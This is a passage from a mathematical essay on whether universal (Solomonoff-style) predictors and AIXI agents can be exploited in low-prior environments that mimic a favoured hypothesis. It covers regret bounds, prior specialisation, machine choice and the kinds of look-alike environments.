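# Can universal predictors be exploited in improbable environments that resemble a favoured hypothesis?

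## What a universal predictor is and what it means to exploit one

A universal predictor is a mathematical rule for forecasting that assumes only that some computer program, perhaps one that tosses coins, could have produced its data. The best-known example goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) to give each sequence of symbols a prior probability that depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer able to run every program) print it. He acknowledged in the abstract that he had few rigorous results. Leonid Levin supplied the rigorous framework around 1970, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

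A universal predictor gives some prior probability to every hypothesis in a vast class, then learns by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the data well. A designer can give almost all the prior probability to one favoured hypothesis and still have a universal predictor, as long as every other hypothesis gets some. Suppose one of those other hypotheses is true, but the world looks almost exactly like what the favoured hypothesis describes. Could somebody exploit the predictor there, and would it matter, given how little prior probability that world had? A short inequality answers much of this for a system that only forecasts, but it has no counterpart for a system that acts.

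### Mixing all computable environments

The predictor receives bits one at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to a 1 and to a 0. Working with bits loses little generality. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that weather forecasting, stock-market forecasting and classification can all be treated as continuing a sequence.

An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite string of bits. The probability that the data begin with $x$ is written $\mu(x)$. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of $x$ splits between its two continuations, so $\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x)$. The probability of a 1 after $x$ is $\mu(x1)/\mu(x)$. A fair coin gives every string of length $t$ probability $2^{-t}$, while a deterministic law such as "always 1" puts all its probability on a single infinite sequence. An environment is computable if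 a program can calculate $\mu(x)$ for every $x$.

There are only countably many programs, so the computable environments fit in one infinite list, and one can add them up with weights:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(x),\qquad w(\nu)>0,\qquad \sum_\nu w(\nu)\le 1.$$

This sum, written $\xi$ (xi), is the universal mixture, and $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of the environment $\nu$. After seeing $x$, the predictor gives the next bit probability $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$ of being 1. Sterkenburg shows that the same predictor can be described as a weighted vote among the environments, updated after each bit. The predictor multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment had given to the bit, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. If "always 1" and "fair coin" start with equal weights, then after ten 1s in a row "always 1" has 1,024 times the weight of "fair coin".

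The usual weights are $w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. Each extra bit halves the weight. (No program in the code is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the weights sum to at most 1.) Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see this choice as reconciling Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, with William of Occam, who preferred the simplest. They also describe a second route to nearly the same predictor, which runs a universal machine on coin flips instead of a chosen program and takes the probability that the output begins with $x$. A given program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs dominate without a separate assumption of simplicity, and the result agrees with the mixture up to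 a constant factor. Complexity depends on which universal machine one picks, so a designer can use that choice to favour a hypothesis.

### Why regret has a ceiling

Log loss is the theory's usual measure of how badly a forecast went. If the predictor gave probability $p$ to the bit that then appeared, it loses $-\log_2 p$ bits. A forecast of one half loses 1 bit, a forecast of 1/1,024 loses 10, and complete confidence in the right answer loses nothing. The successive probabilities over a whole string $x$ multiply to $\xi(x)$, so the total loss is $-\log_2 \xi(x)$.

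Regret compares this with the loss of a predictor that knew the true environment $\mu$ from the start:

$$R(x) = -\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \mu(x) = \log_2\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

The mixture $\xi(x)$ is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of them is $w(\mu)\mu(x)$. Dropping all the others can only make the sum smaller. Hence

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ w(\mu)\,\mu(x)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad R(x)\ \le\ \log_2\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

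That is the whole proof. With the usual weights the ceiling is just $K(\mu)$ bits.

If an environment has weight $2^{-20}$, a little under one in a million, the predictor's regret there never exceeds 20 bits, however long the data run. If the environment is also deterministic, an informed predictor has zero loss, so all of the universal predictor's loss is regret. The bound then allows the universal predictor to give the correct answer a probability of one half twenty times, or a probability of $2^{-20}$ once, but not both.

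The inequality holds on every finite string, without averaging and whether or not $\mu$ produced the data. This makes it stronger than most guarantees in statistics, but it limits only regret, not total loss. On a fair coin, the universal predictor will keep losing about a bit per toss forever, and so will a predictor that knows the coin is fair. When the environment is random, regret can fall as well as rise, because the mixture sometimes predicts the data better than $\mu$ does. The bound applies to cumulative regret at each moment, not to the sum of the increases alone.

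A finite budget for error means that errors must thin out. Hutter gives Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978 in this form: add up, over all time, the expected squared gap between the probability that $\xi$ gives to the next bit and the one that $\mu$ gives, and the total is at most $\tfrac12 \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, plus a constant. So the gap shrinks to zero with $\mu$-probability 1, a qualification that leaves room for exceptional sequences. Hutter also has a version for people who care about mistakes or costs more than about bits. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, and the informed predictor expects to lose $L$ in total, the universal predictor expects to lose at most

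$$2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+2\sqrt{L\,\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}$$

more than that. For a complexity of 20 bits and an informed predictor that never errs, the excess stays below 28. If the informed predictor keeps losing, the permitted excess grows too, though only with the square root of those losses.

These totals don't determine when the errors occur. The predictor may make most of its errors in the first few minutes or on a single day far in the future. The look-alike environments that matter here are those in which most of the errors can come late.

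### The class that the theory really uses

The mixture above runs over computable environments, but no program can list all of these environments and nothing else, and the mixture over them is not computable. Levin's framework therefore uses a wider class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

"Lower semicomputable" means that a program can print estimates of a probability that rise towards its true value, though we can't tell from the estimates how close they are. "Semimeasure" means that some probability may be lost, so that $\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)$ may be less than $\nu(x)$. This can happen because a program made of random coin flips may print 0110 and then run forever without printing anything else. The probability of such a program counts towards 0110 but not towards 01100 or 01101.

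The wider class contains every computable environment, a program can list its members, and the universal mixture over the class is itself a member. The proof of the regret bound still holds, because it uses only the fact that a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as each term. However, nobody could run the resulting predictor. Sterkenburg proves that the mixture's predictions, which are ratios of two of its probabilities, are not even lower semicomputable. A program can approach them in the limit, but its next estimate may be no better than its last. For this reason, he doubts that the construction counts as a prediction method at all. His doubt matters less for the question of exploitation, since it is still useful to know about a loss that even an ideal predictor cannot avoid.

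### From forecasting to acting

A predictor watches. An agent also does things, and what it sees next depends on what it did. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, set this out in cycles. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps every possible history to the next action. An environment now gives the probability of percepts for each sequence of actions, with the restriction that earlier percepts cannot depend on later actions. The universal mixture keeps its form:

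$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

Here the leaking probability is the probability that no percept arrives, which could mean that the environment has ended or the agent has died. Leike and Hutter mention both interpretations and say that their results don't depend on either.

The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, with rewards at different times discounted. Let $\gamma_t \ge 0$ be the discount on step $t$ and let $\Gamma$ be the sum of all the discounts, which must be finite. Then

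$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_t r_t\Big],$$

a number between 0 and 1. The best value that any policy achieves in $\mu$ is $V^*_\mu$.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best policy under the mixture, meaning that it maximises $V^\pi_\xi$ after every history. To choose an action, it considers every possible future, weights the rewards in each by the probability that $\xi$ assigns to that future given the past, and picks the action with the highest expected total, assuming that it will choose later actions in the same way. Ties can be broken either way, so more than one policy can be called AIXI. No computer can run AIXI or the predictor it uses.

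Hutter states that no active agent can have regret bounds like those for prediction. A passive predictor's forecasts don't change the sequence it is predicting, so it sees the evidence against its errors. AIXI sees only what follows from its own actions, so it can miss such evidence. Leike and Hutter say that AIXI learns to predict on-policy, which means that it learns the value of the actions it takes but, in general, not the value of those it doesn't take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews the counterexamples to the conjecture that AIXI would still come to act optimally in every computable environment. In these counterexamples, a bad choice of prior is enough to prevent it from doing so.

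### What "exploit" can mean

Exploiting a predictor or an agent means causing a loss by choosing, or making use of, an environment that it misjudges. How serious this is depends on what counts as the loss.

The mildest reading counts log loss. An environment exploits the predictor to the extent that it causes regret, and the ceiling is $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$ bits.

Another reading counts money. Let the predictor act as a bookmaker and offer odds that match its probabilities. The classical model is John Kelly's of 1956, and *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) restates it as a horse race. Alice spreads her wealth over the possible outcomes, Bob sets the odds, and when an outcome occurs Alice's wealth grows or shrinks by the fraction she had placed on it divided by the probability that Bob's odds imply. Her money grows fastest in the long run if she bets in proportion to the true probabilities.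 Put $\xi$ in Bob's place and let Alice bet by the true $\mu$. After the string $x$ her fortune has changed by the factor

$$\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{w(\mu)},$$

whose logarithm is exactly the regret. This is a case of a general identity that *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) places at the centre of statistical testing: the score of a bet is a likelihood ratio, every likelihood ratio is the score of some bet, and the scores of successive bets multiply.

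So one bit of regret is one doubling of Alice's money. A ceiling of 20 bits would let her turn one dollar into as much as \$1,048,576. The ceiling applies only to someone who reinvests a single starting stake and bets by a rule that the mixture contains. A clairvoyant who saw a fair coin's tosses in advance would double her money at every toss without limit. For a typical run of tosses, the shortest program that describes what she knows is about as long as the run itself.

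An agent's loss is the reward it misses, measured by $V^*_\mu - V^{\mathrm{AIXI}}_\mu$, the value that the best policy would obtain in the true environment minus the value that AIXI obtains there. Bits of surprise are a poor measure of this loss, because a single wrong action may surprise the agent only moderately and still lead it into a trap, a state of low reward that it cannot leave.

### A bridge that nearly always holds

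Suppose a predictor records a 1 for each day a bridge holds. Its prior gives 99 per cent of the weight to the law that the bridge holds every day. In fact the bridge fails only on days 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on, and the prior gave that environment a weight of $2^{-20}$. For the first 999 days, the law matches the truth. Over those days, rivals that predict otherwise lose weight, so the predictor's confidence in the law rises or stays the same.

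The predictor never becomes certain that the next bit will be a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter show that with the usual weights, after $n$ 1s in a row, a universal predictor still gives a 0 a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$. This probability is very slightly higher after 1,000,000 days, a number with a short description, than after 982,093. But it is tiny in either case, and on the morning of day 1,000 all three of the following people are relying on a forecast that is about to fail.

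A forecaster on the bank, who only writes down probabilities, takes a heavy loss that day, but her total regret over that failure and all later ones cannot exceed 20 bits. A gambler who knows the true pattern had won almost nothing before then, because the odds nearly matched her own beliefs. She now collects, but the same limit holds her to about a million times her stake. A traveller who uses the same probabilities to decide each morning whether to cross goes ahead and falls into a ravine with no way out. The 20 bits limit his surprise, but they don't limit the reward he would have gathered over the rest of his life had he stayed on the bank.

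This world differs only by a short clause about exceptions from the law to which the predictor gives nearly all its weight, and 999 days of observations have not distinguished the two. The question is how much harm that resemblance makes possible in each of the three cases, and whether the world's prior weight of one in a million is reason enough to disregard it.

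## How a prior is specialised and what other environments pay

The predictor at the bridge started with 99 per cent of its weight on one law. The usual weights are seldom so lopsided, so suppose a designer chose them, perhaps because the same law had held for a century at other bridges. Specialising a prior, in this sense, means giving one environment much more weight while leaving some on every other environment. A designer can do this by changing the weights directly or by choosing a different universal machine. If the system only forecasts, both methods add surprisingly little prediction error in the other environments.

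### Mixing the favourite in by hand

Take a universal mixture $\xi$, a favoured hypothesis $\nu$ and a number $q$ between 0 and 1, and define

$$\xi'(x)=(1-q)\,\nu(x)+q\,\xi(x).$$

Under $\xi'$, the data come from $\nu$ with probability $1-q$ and from the old mixture otherwise. Every environment keeps $q$ times its old weight, and $\nu$ receives an extra $1-q$. No weight drops to zero, so $\xi'$ is still universal. Leike and Hutter call this result the Mixing Mixtures lemma and prove it by writing down the new weights. The lemma requires $q$ to be rational and $\nu$ to be in the class already, which keeps the blend lower semicomputable. It also covers environments that respond to actions, so the same method can specialise an agent.

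Dropping the first term, as in the proof of the regret bound, leaves $\xi'(x)\ge q\,\xi(x)$, and therefore

$$-\log_2 \xi'(x)\ \le\ -\log_2 \xi(x)+\log_2\frac1q .$$

The specialised predictor loses at most $\log_2(1/q)$ bits more than the original on every sequence, whatever produced it. Dropping the second term instead bounds its regret in $\nu$ by $\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}$.

Suppose that $\nu$ has a complexity of 200 bits and that the designer sets $q=1/1024$. The ceiling on regret in $\nu$ then falls from 200 bits to $\log_2(1024/1023)$, or about 0.0014 bits. In every other environment the ceiling rises by 10 bits, for example from 50 to 60 in one of complexity 50 and from 5,000 to 5,010 in one of complexity 5,000. The rise is small because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the environment's weight. Dividing the weight by 1,024 halves it ten times, and each halving adds one bit.

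| Share $q$ left to the old mixture | Ceiling on regret in $\nu$ (bits) | Most that any sequence can cost extra (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 0.093 | 4 |
| 1/1,024 | 0.0014 | 10 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 0.0000014 | 20 |

The even split in the table's first row lowers the ceiling in $\nu$ from 200 bits to 1, and the later rows save less than one further bit. A designer who cares only about total log loss therefore has little reason to go beyond an even split, but one who needs confident forecasts from the start might, because with $q=1/2$ the predictor initially gives half its weight to the old mixture.

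The specialised predictor loses at most 10 bits more than the original. It reaches this maximum if the data contradict $\nu$ outright, because then $\nu(x)=0$ and $\xi'(x)=q\,\xi(x)$. From then on the two predictors make identical forecasts, since the factor $q$ cancels in the ratio $\xi'(x1)/\xi'(x)$. On data that $\nu$ predicts well, the specialised predictor loses fewer bits than the original.

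Other measures of loss rise too. A gambler who knows the true environment can now multiply her stake by up to 1,024 times as much as before. Hutter's bound on the excess loss from decisions, for an environment of 20 bits and an informed predictor that never errs, rises from just below 28 to just below 42. In the bridge example, if the designer reached 99 per cent by mixing with $q=1/100$, the designer added about 6.6 of the 20 bits that separate the predictor from the true pattern, and the other 13.4 were already there.

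### Building the favourite into the machine

The second method keeps the rule $2^{-K}$ but changes the machine used to measure $K$. Solomonoff called a machine $U$ universal if, for every machine $V$, there is a fixed string $v$ such that $U$, given $v$ followed by any input $x$, does what $V$ does with $x$. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) contrasts this with Kolmogorov's weaker requirement that descriptions on $U$ be at most a constant longer than on any other machine. A machine that accepts only programs of even length can meet Kolmogorov's requirement but not Solomonoff's. The difference matters here because $v$ is a compiler, and its length limits how far $U$'s probability for a string can fall below $V$'s. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states that if the code for a machine $T$ has $\ell$ bits, the universal distribution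 gives every string at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that $T$ gives it.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how far a prior can be specialised. Its example starts with a string $s$ that records a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal machine, $s$ almost certainly has no short program, and its probability is around $2^{-1,000,000}$. A second machine prints $s$ if its input is 0, and if its input begins with 1, it passes the rest to the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, because every old program still works with a 1 in front, but it gives $s$ a probability above one half.

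The same construction reproduces direct mixing. Suppose a machine reads ten bits, then runs the old universal machine on the rest of its input if all ten are 1s. Otherwise it runs $\nu$, using the remaining bits for any coin tosses $\nu$ needs. Given random bits, this machine generates exactly the mixture with $q=1/1024$. More generally, Sterkenburg presents a representation theorem showing that choosing a universal machine and choosing a computable set of weights lead to the same class of predictors.

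Changing the machine can also shorten programs that use $\nu$ as a component, which changing a single weight cannot do. In the example above, a program can run $\nu$ but can't use it as a part of something else. Suppose instead that the machine keeps the 200-bit description of $\nu$ on a spare tape, which a program can use if it starts with 0 but not if it starts with 1. Every old program still works with a 1 added to the front, which makes it one bit longer. A program that contained its own copy of the 200 bits can instead start with 0 and replace the copy with a short instruction to read the tape. If that instruction takes 9 bits, the program for $\nu$ itself shrinks from 200 bits to 10. This gives $\nu$ a weight of about one in a thousand, far less than mixing gave it, but every program that builds on $\nu$ also becomes shorter, including programs for worlds that merely resemble it.

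*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) supplies background knowledge as an extra string that programs may consult. It notes that one can always hardcode such a finite string into another universal machine, and the procedure is then ordinary Solomonoff induction. It still recommends that people keep a minimal machine as a shared reference and run their preferred languages on it through interpreters, so that what they have added stays visible.

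### Compiler length and the invariance theorem

Write $K_U(V)$ for the length of the shortest string that makes $U$ behave as $V$. The invariance theorem states that, for every string $s$,

$$K_U(s)\ \le\ K_U(V)+K_V(s).$$

Putting the shortest compiler for $V$ in front of the shortest $V$-program for $s$ gives a $U$-program for $s$, which proves the bound. The same argument works for environments. Exchanging $U$ and $V$ gives a bound in the other direction, so the complexity of a string or environment differs between two universal machines by at most the length of the longer compiler.

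Compiler length therefore measures how far a prior has been specialised, using one number for each direction of translation. Call the ten-bit machine $U'$ and the machine it came from $U$. $U'$ needs only ten 1s to simulate $U$, so no environment's complexity rises by more than 10 bits. $U$ needs a description of $\nu$ and a little bookkeeping to simulate $U'$, slightly over 200 bits in total, so no environment's complexity falls by more than that. For Müller's machine the numbers are 1 and roughly a million. The first number, which limits the increase for other environments, can be tiny even when the second is enormous.

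*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual attitude in algorithmic information theory, which is that the choice of machine is largely insignificant and that one proves only theorems that hold for every choice. The regret bound is such a theorem. Sterkenburg points out that how reassuring this is depends on whether one chooses the machines or the sequence first. If one fixes two machines and lets a sequence grow, its complexities per symbol on the two machines converge. But if one fixes the sequence first and then chooses the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount. For any two of these universal predictors, there are even some sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

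The constants are also not small relative to the quantities in question. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) estimate that programs for some simple encodings and transformations are around 100 to 500 bits long, which they call relatively small. That is small compared with a megabyte of data, but a hypothesis with a complexity of 200 bits on one reasonable machine could have a complexity of 50 or 600 bits on another. The complexity of a single hypothesis therefore means little unless we specify the machine.

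### When the predictor is only approximately right

The ten-bit price assumes that the predictor computes the mixture exactly, which nobody can do. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what happens when a predictor is merely close. Let its expected total log loss, on data drawn from the mixture, exceed the ideal by at most $\eta$ bits. In an environment of weight $w$, the limit on total squared error, which for the ideal predictor is of order $\log(1/w)$, rises to the order of

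$$\log\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w},$$

and Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case, for infinitely many environments. (They used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they say they then checked and revised.)

The construction behind the lower bound starts with an opening sequence to which the mixture gives a probability of one in a million. The predictor matches the ideal one everywhere, except that after this opening it forecasts the next thousand bits as if they were coin tosses. This raises its average loss by at most a thousandth of a bit. But in a deterministic environment that always begins with that opening, it makes a thousand useless forecasts in a row.

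Specialisation with $q=1/1024$ divides the weights of all other environments by 1,024. The logarithmic term rises by 10, as before, but the second term grows 1,024-fold. For an environment with an original weight of $2^{-20}$ and a training error of $2^{-20}$ bits, the second term rises from 1 to 1,024. Changing the universal machine has a similar effect. If the two machines' complexities differ by at most $c$ bits, the limit on average error under the new machine's prior includes a term of order $4^{c}\eta$.

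This damage need not appear in an average, because the excess error weighted by the prior is at most $\eta\ln 2$, however badly the predictor does in some rare environment. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can score well on broad benchmarks and fail in unusual settings, though they offer a theorem and no experiment. They also analyse fine-tuning as a form of direct mixing, in which some of the training data comes from the favoured tasks and the rest from the original ones. For the original tasks, the limit on average error grows with $\log(1/q)+\eta/q$, where $q$ is the share of training that they retain. So when the predictor is approximate, the added error in other environments stays low only if $\eta$ is small compared with the weights that specialisation leaves them.

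### The search for a machine that nobody chose

All of this measures how specialised a prior is relative to some starting machine. If one machine were neutral, a specialised prior would be a measurable distortion of that machine's prior. Müller tried to find such a standard. The machine that prints the million coin tosses seems unnatural, and it is also hard to emulate. An ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to emulate it, while the coin-toss machine needs only one bit to emulate an ordinary machine. Perhaps unnatural machines are those that other machines seldom emulate by chance.

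Müller made this precise as a random walk. After a universal computer reads one bit, the way it treats the rest of its input defines another computer. The walk moves to that computer if it is also universal. If both 0 and 1 lead to universal computers, each bit is chosen with probability 1/2. A stationary distribution, one that a further step leaves unchanged, would give each machine a natural probability. Averaging over machines would then give each string a probability that didn't depend on any particular machine.

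No such distribution exists. Müller constructs an infinite chain of universal computers in which the $i$-th leads to the next unless the coming $i$ bits are all zeros, in which case it leads back to an ordinary machine. The chance of never meeting the fatal run of zeros is

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots\approx 0.289,$$

so a walk that enters at the start of the chain has at least that chance of never coming back. Some restricted sets of computers do have a stationary distribution, but then someone has to choose the set.

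Müller believes that every other attempt will fail as well, and gives a reason that doesn't depend on random walks. Strings stand for things, and one can relabel the things by any computable one-to-one scheme. Relabelling the outputs of all computers doesn't change the pattern of which computers emulate which, so nothing in that pattern can favour one labelling over another. This proves the point for Müller's own construction, but for all conceivable constructions it is a good argument from analogy rather than a proof. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) also supports Müller's view. It shows that putting a prior over all universal machines and averaging gives the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction, so the choice of machine becomes a choice of prior over machines. Leike and Hutter draw a similar conclusion about the proposal to admit only machines with short compilers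 to and from a reference machine, because somebody must still pick the reference machine.

Sterkenburg draws the most sceptical conclusion. On his account, universal predictors are distinctive because they converge on the right forecasts in every computable environment, and they all do so equally well. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them, and any argument for a particular machine is an argument for a particular inductive bias, the kind of assumption that universality was supposed to make unnecessary. He adds that any computable forecasting method counts as an approximation to some universal predictor, given a suitable choice of machine and resource limits. The advice to approximate the universal ideal then amounts to little more than advice to include many hypotheses.

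If he is right, "specialised" is a relative term, because every universal prior favours some environments over others, and the designer at the bridge replaced one bias with another. The regret bound still depends only on the weight the predictor gives to the true environment, regardless of who chose that weight or why.

### Does doing well on average mean doing badly here?

One objection to universal agents is that an agent that performs optimally on average over all computable environments must sacrifice performance in the one we live in. This is partly right, because weights sum to at most 1, so no predictor can give high weight to every environment, and a predictor built for one world will beat a universal one there.

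For forecasting, though, the sacrifice has a known limit. In an environment with a complexity of 200 bits, the limit is 200 bits over all time, and mixing reduces it to a fraction of a bit while keeping the predictor universal. The goal of good average performance doesn't determine how much to sacrifice, because the designer chooses the weights in the average.

The weights in the average also change as evidence arrives. Suppose $\nu$ is deterministic, true, and starts at a weight of $2^{-200}$. By the time the predictor has lost 199 bits in learning it, the weight of $\nu$ has risen to one half. A designer can complete this learning in advance by giving the predictor old records, which specialises it without anyone having to write $\nu$ down. An ideal predictor could use records in almost any format, though its loss would include the bits needed to describe how they relate to later observations.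 A program with limited computing time may have to spend most of it finding that relation.

Even a predictor that has seen every record must spread its remaining weight over environments that match those records but have different futures. Its prediction is a compromise between them, and is poor exactly when the true environment has little weight. The regret bound still limits how much worse a forecaster does as a result, but the objection is stronger for an agent.

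### No Free Lunch and the reply

The No Free Lunch theorems may seem to support the objection. Lattimore and Hutter state a version for classification, in which a learner sees the correct labels of some items and must guess the rest. Every algorithm has the same average error on the unseen items if all possible labellings are weighted equally. That error is one half with two labels and nine tenths with ten.

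The proof assumes that all labellings are equally likely, so the labels already seen carry no information about the others. Lattimore and Hutter give the example that after a thousand years of blue skies, green would be just as likely as blue tomorrow. They replace the uniform distribution with a normalised version of Solomonoff's prior and show that, with two labels, some algorithm then has an expected error below one half. Suppose all but a fixed number of items are training items, and every training item has the label 1. As the number of items grows, the rule "everything is 1" keeps a fixed amount of prior probability, while the probability of each other labelling that fits the training items shrinks towards zero. Guessing 1 for the rest therefore beats chance, and in all other cases the algorithm can at least match chance.

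The two results differ in whether they assume that all problems are equally likely. Dropping that assumption isn't quite enough to give some algorithms an advantage, because some non-uniform distributions with the right symmetries also make all algorithms equal. Lattimore and Hutter call their proposition "extremely weak" because the advantage over chance may be minute. They also describe the bias towards simplicity as universal, meaning that it favours no style of structured problem over another. That is hard to accept without qualification, because on Müller's machine one particular run of a million coin tosses is about as simple as anything can be.

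The uniform assumption, which counts all bit sequences equally, does only limited harm to a predictor scored by log loss. It is the same as assuming a fair coin, and the fair coin is one of the environments in the mixture. The universal predictor's regret there is at most the complexity of the coin, and the specialised predictor's is at most 10 bits more. So even where nothing can be learnt, trying to learn adds at most a fixed number of bits to the loss.

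Errors can be worse in classification from a fixed training set, because the learner receives no later corrections. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the sixteen four-bit strings, each labelled with its own first bit. If a learner that picks the simplest consistent rule trains on the first eight strings, which all begin with 0, it will probably choose "always 0" and misclassify all eight remaining strings. Randomly chosen training strings would very probably have exposed the mistake. With longer strings, more examples from the same half would only have made the wrong rule look better.

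## What makes an environment resemble the favoured one

Some environments have little prior weight but produce the data that a favoured hypothesis $\nu$ would produce, either for a long time or on most occasions. A predictor that strongly favours $\nu$ has more difficulty in these environments than in one that looks nothing like $\nu$, where the data contradict $\nu$ at once and the predictor recovers quickly. An environment can resemble $\nu$ in four ways, which differ in when the evidence against $\nu$ arrives and whether it arrives at all.

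### Four kinds of look-alike

A delayed look-alike matches $\nu$ until some time $T$ and then differs. Suppose $\nu$ is the law that a lamp flashes every second. In the look-alike $\mu$, the lamp does the same until second 1,000,000, when it stops for good. Before then, the two environments give every observation the same probability.

A look-alike with marked exceptions departs from $\nu$ only on certain occasions and then returns to it, like the bridge that fails on days 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on. The date marks the exceptions in that example, but a rare warning signal in the data could mark them instead. If the exceptions thin out, the share of days on which $\nu$ forecasts correctly approaches 100 per cent, even though its forecasts are wrong infinitely often.

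A statistically close look-alike differs slightly from $\nu$ at every step. If $\nu$ is a fair coin and $\mu$ is a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, every finite run of tosses is possible under both. How much the difference matters depends on how the forecasts are used. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) compares two coins that produce a 1 with probability 1/3 and 1/4. Someone who only guesses the likelier outcome will guess 0 every time, whichever coin they believe is in use, and so will make the same mistakes. But if a bookmaker sets odds for the 1/4 coin while the 1/3 coin is in use, an informed gambler can double her money about once every 40 tosses in the long run.

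Only an agent can mistake an on-policy look-alike for $\nu$. The look-alike matches $\nu$ in everything that follows from the actions the agent takes, but differs in what would follow from an action the agent never takes. Suppose a control room has a switch that is disconnected in $\nu$ but turns off the lights in $\mu$. The operator's records will be the same in both environments as long as she never touches the switch.

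### Which kinds the data can tell apart

After the data $x$, Bayes' rule gives the relative weight of two environments as

$$\frac{w(\mu\mid x)}{w(\nu\mid x)}=\frac{w(\mu)}{w(\nu)}\cdot\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}.$$

Only the last factor depends on the data, and its logarithm measures the evidence for $\mu$ over $\nu$ in bits. With the lamp, the evidence is 0 bits until second 1,000,000, when a single observation refutes $\nu$. The first failure of the bridge refutes the law that the bridge always holds, but the predictor still has to learn when the other failures will come.

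With the coins, evidence builds up gradually. If the 51 per cent coin is in use, each toss adds on average about 0.00029 bits in its favour. If its prior weight was a million times smaller than the fair coin's, it starts about 20 bits behind and needs about 69,000 tosses to catch up. A larger difference between the coins shows sooner. Leike uses coins with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 to show that data can distinguish two environments without ever refuting either. Each 1 doubles the ratio in favour of the 2/3 coin and each 0 halves it. If that coin is in use, the evidence for it grows on average by a third of a bit per toss, so it takes about 60 tosses to make up 20 bits.

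With the untouched switch, the evidence stays at 0 bits for ever.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such cases in 1962. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, it concerns two observers who start with different priors and watch the same data indefinitely. Suppose one of them is right about the environment, and the other gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in that environment, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability 1, their forecasts merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero. The events may concern the whole infinite future, such as "the lamp will never stop".

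A universal mixture meets the condition in every environment in its class, because it gives each event at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. Sterkenburg uses this to derive the convergence of Bayesian mixtures from the theorem. So the predictor's forecasts will converge to those of the true $\mu$ however strongly a designer favours $\nu$, as long as $\mu$ has nonzero weight.

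The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. For almost a million seconds, the predictor may assign a probability close to 0 to the lamp stopping at second 1,000,000, even though this is certain in the true environment. The theorem allows the predictor's probabilities for the future to differ almost completely from the true ones during all that time.

Good average accuracy is a weaker property than merging. In another of Leike's examples, every observation is a 1. The forecaster predicts 1 with certainty except at increasingly rare steps, where it gives 0 and 1 equal chances. Its average error goes to zero, but its forecasts are off by one half infinitely often. A universal predictor can't keep making such errors in an environment that has positive prior weight.

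Some differences also remain unsettled however much passive data a forecaster collects. Suppose the $n$-th toss lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{10n}$. Over infinitely many tosses, the expected evidence against a fair coin adds up to less than 0.05 bits. But confusing the two coins does a forecaster little harm, since the forecasts for them become almost identical.

A difference between the environment and the favoured one can matter a great deal to an agent even if it never appears in the data. Merging applies only to the histories that the environment and the agent's policy produce together, so AIXI learns only about the results of its own policy. Leike points out that an agent that keeps trying every action learns about all of them, though one of them may lead into a trap.

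### Why a close copy cannot be very improbable

A look-alike's resemblance to $\nu$ can also put a limit on how improbable it is. Let $K(\mu\mid\nu)$ be the number of extra bits needed to describe $\mu$ when a shortest description of $\nu$ is already available. Then

$$K(\mu)\ \le\ K(\nu)+K(\mu\mid\nu)+c .$$

The inequality holds because a program for $\mu$ can be built from three parts: the shortest program for $\nu$, the shortest instructions for turning $\nu$ into $\mu$, and a fixed piece of code that applies the instructions to the program. The constant $c$ is the length of the fixed piece, which depends on the universal machine but not on $\nu$ or $\mu$. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) lists a closely related rule that applying a computable function to an object raises its complexity by at most the complexity of the function, plus a constant.

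With the usual weights, the inequality becomes

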